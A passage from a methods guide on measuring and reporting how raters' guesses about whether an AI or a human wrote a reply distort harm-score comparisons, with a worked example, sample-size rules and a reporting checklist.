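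A team that is unwilling to deceive raters can randomly show or hide the true source labels. This measures how the AI label affects scores for AI replies and how the human label affects scores for human replies, but not how scores change when a rater is wrong about the source.

### Combining leakage with the label effect

The team can now estimate how much leakage has distorted a comparison between AI and human replies. In an invented example, suppose raters give a reply a harm score 0.30 points lower when they believe an AI wrote it than when they believe a human did, and raters who don't know score it midway between the two. Compared with not knowing, believing an AI wrote the reply lowers its score by 0.15 points, and believing a human wrote it raises the score by the same amount.

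With the guesses in the earlier table, the average shift for AI replies is −0.15 × 0.40 = −0.06, because 60 raters in 100 guessed "AI" and 20 guessed "human". For human replies it is +0.15 × 0.10 = +0.015. The distortion in the gap between them is the difference:

(−0.30 / 2) × (0.40 + 0.10) = −0.075

Leakage would therefore make AI replies look 0.075 points less harmful relative to human replies. Multiplying the label effect by the Simple index gives the same answer (−0.30 × 0.25). If raters identified every source correctly, the distortion would be the full −0.30. If they believed that an AI had written everything, it would be zero, because scores for AI and human replies would fall equally. *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (2016) similarly concludes that the bias from beliefs in trials is smallest when people guess at random or when both groups believe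 the same thing.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **A suspicion works like a label.** A rater who only suspects an AI may react less than one who has been told, in which case −0.075 is too large.
- **Guesses reflect clues to the source, not the score.** If raters guessed "AI" because they had already found a reply harmless, some of the 0.25 isn't leakage.
- **The label effect is the same for everyone and every reply.** If the raters who are best at spotting AI also react to it most strongly, the real distortion is larger.
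- **"Don't know" lies midway.** This makes no difference in the example, because 20% of answers were "don't know" for both sources, but it matters when the shares differ.

He and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the last assumption. Cardiologists changed the AI's measurements by an average of 3.6 percentage points when they thought an AI had made them, 3.4 when they thought a sonographer had, and 1.9 when they were unsure. They guessed the source after finishing their review, so they may have been more willing to name one when they had found something to correct.

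The estimate is also only as precise as its parts. If the 95% intervals were −0.50 to −0.10 for the label effect and 0.13 to 0.37 for the Simple index, the distortion could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.01 to −0.19. A company could ignore that if it were choosing between models a full point apart on the harm scale, but not if they were 0.1 points apart.

### How many ratings are enough?

With 100 guesses per source, a Bang index has a margin of error of up to about 0.2. Halving that to 0.1 takes about four times as many guesses, or nearly 400 per source.

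For the label effect, a common rule of thumb gives the number of ratings per label needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

ratings per label = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 on the seven-point harm scale, detecting a difference of 0.30 takes 16 × (1.5/0.30)², or 400 ratings under each label, if every rating comes from a different person. If each rater instead scores ten replies under the same label, and a rater's scores correlate at 0.1 with each other, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, to 760 ratings from 76 raters. Giving each rater a mixture of labels reduces the number needed, since a harsh rater is then harsh under all of them, but it makes the purpose of the experiment easier to guess. Small studies can detect only large effects. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that with 25 matched pairs and a standard deviation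 of 1, they could detect a difference of about half a point.

By the same rule, detecting a distortion of 0.075 directly would take 6,400 ratings in each group. Estimating leakage and the label effect separately takes far fewer ratings, but the result then depends on the assumptions above.

### What to report

Many evaluations say only that the raters were blinded. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* (2026) is more candid than most, and acknowledges that raters might have recognized a chatbot by its style even after the researchers removed names, logos and timestamps. Readers could judge how serious that risk was in any given study if the report included:

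- what raters saw, and which clues the team knew it had left in
- the classifier's accuracy on new prompts, the accuracy expected by chance, and the clues it relied on
- the full table of guesses by true source, including "don't know", with the wording and timing of the question and the reasons raters gave
- the Bang index for each source and the Simple index, with confidence intervals and no pass mark
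- the label effect, its interval, how much it varied between cases, and the number of raters and cases
- the estimated distortion and the assumptions behind it
- any false labels or cover story, and how the team debriefed the raters
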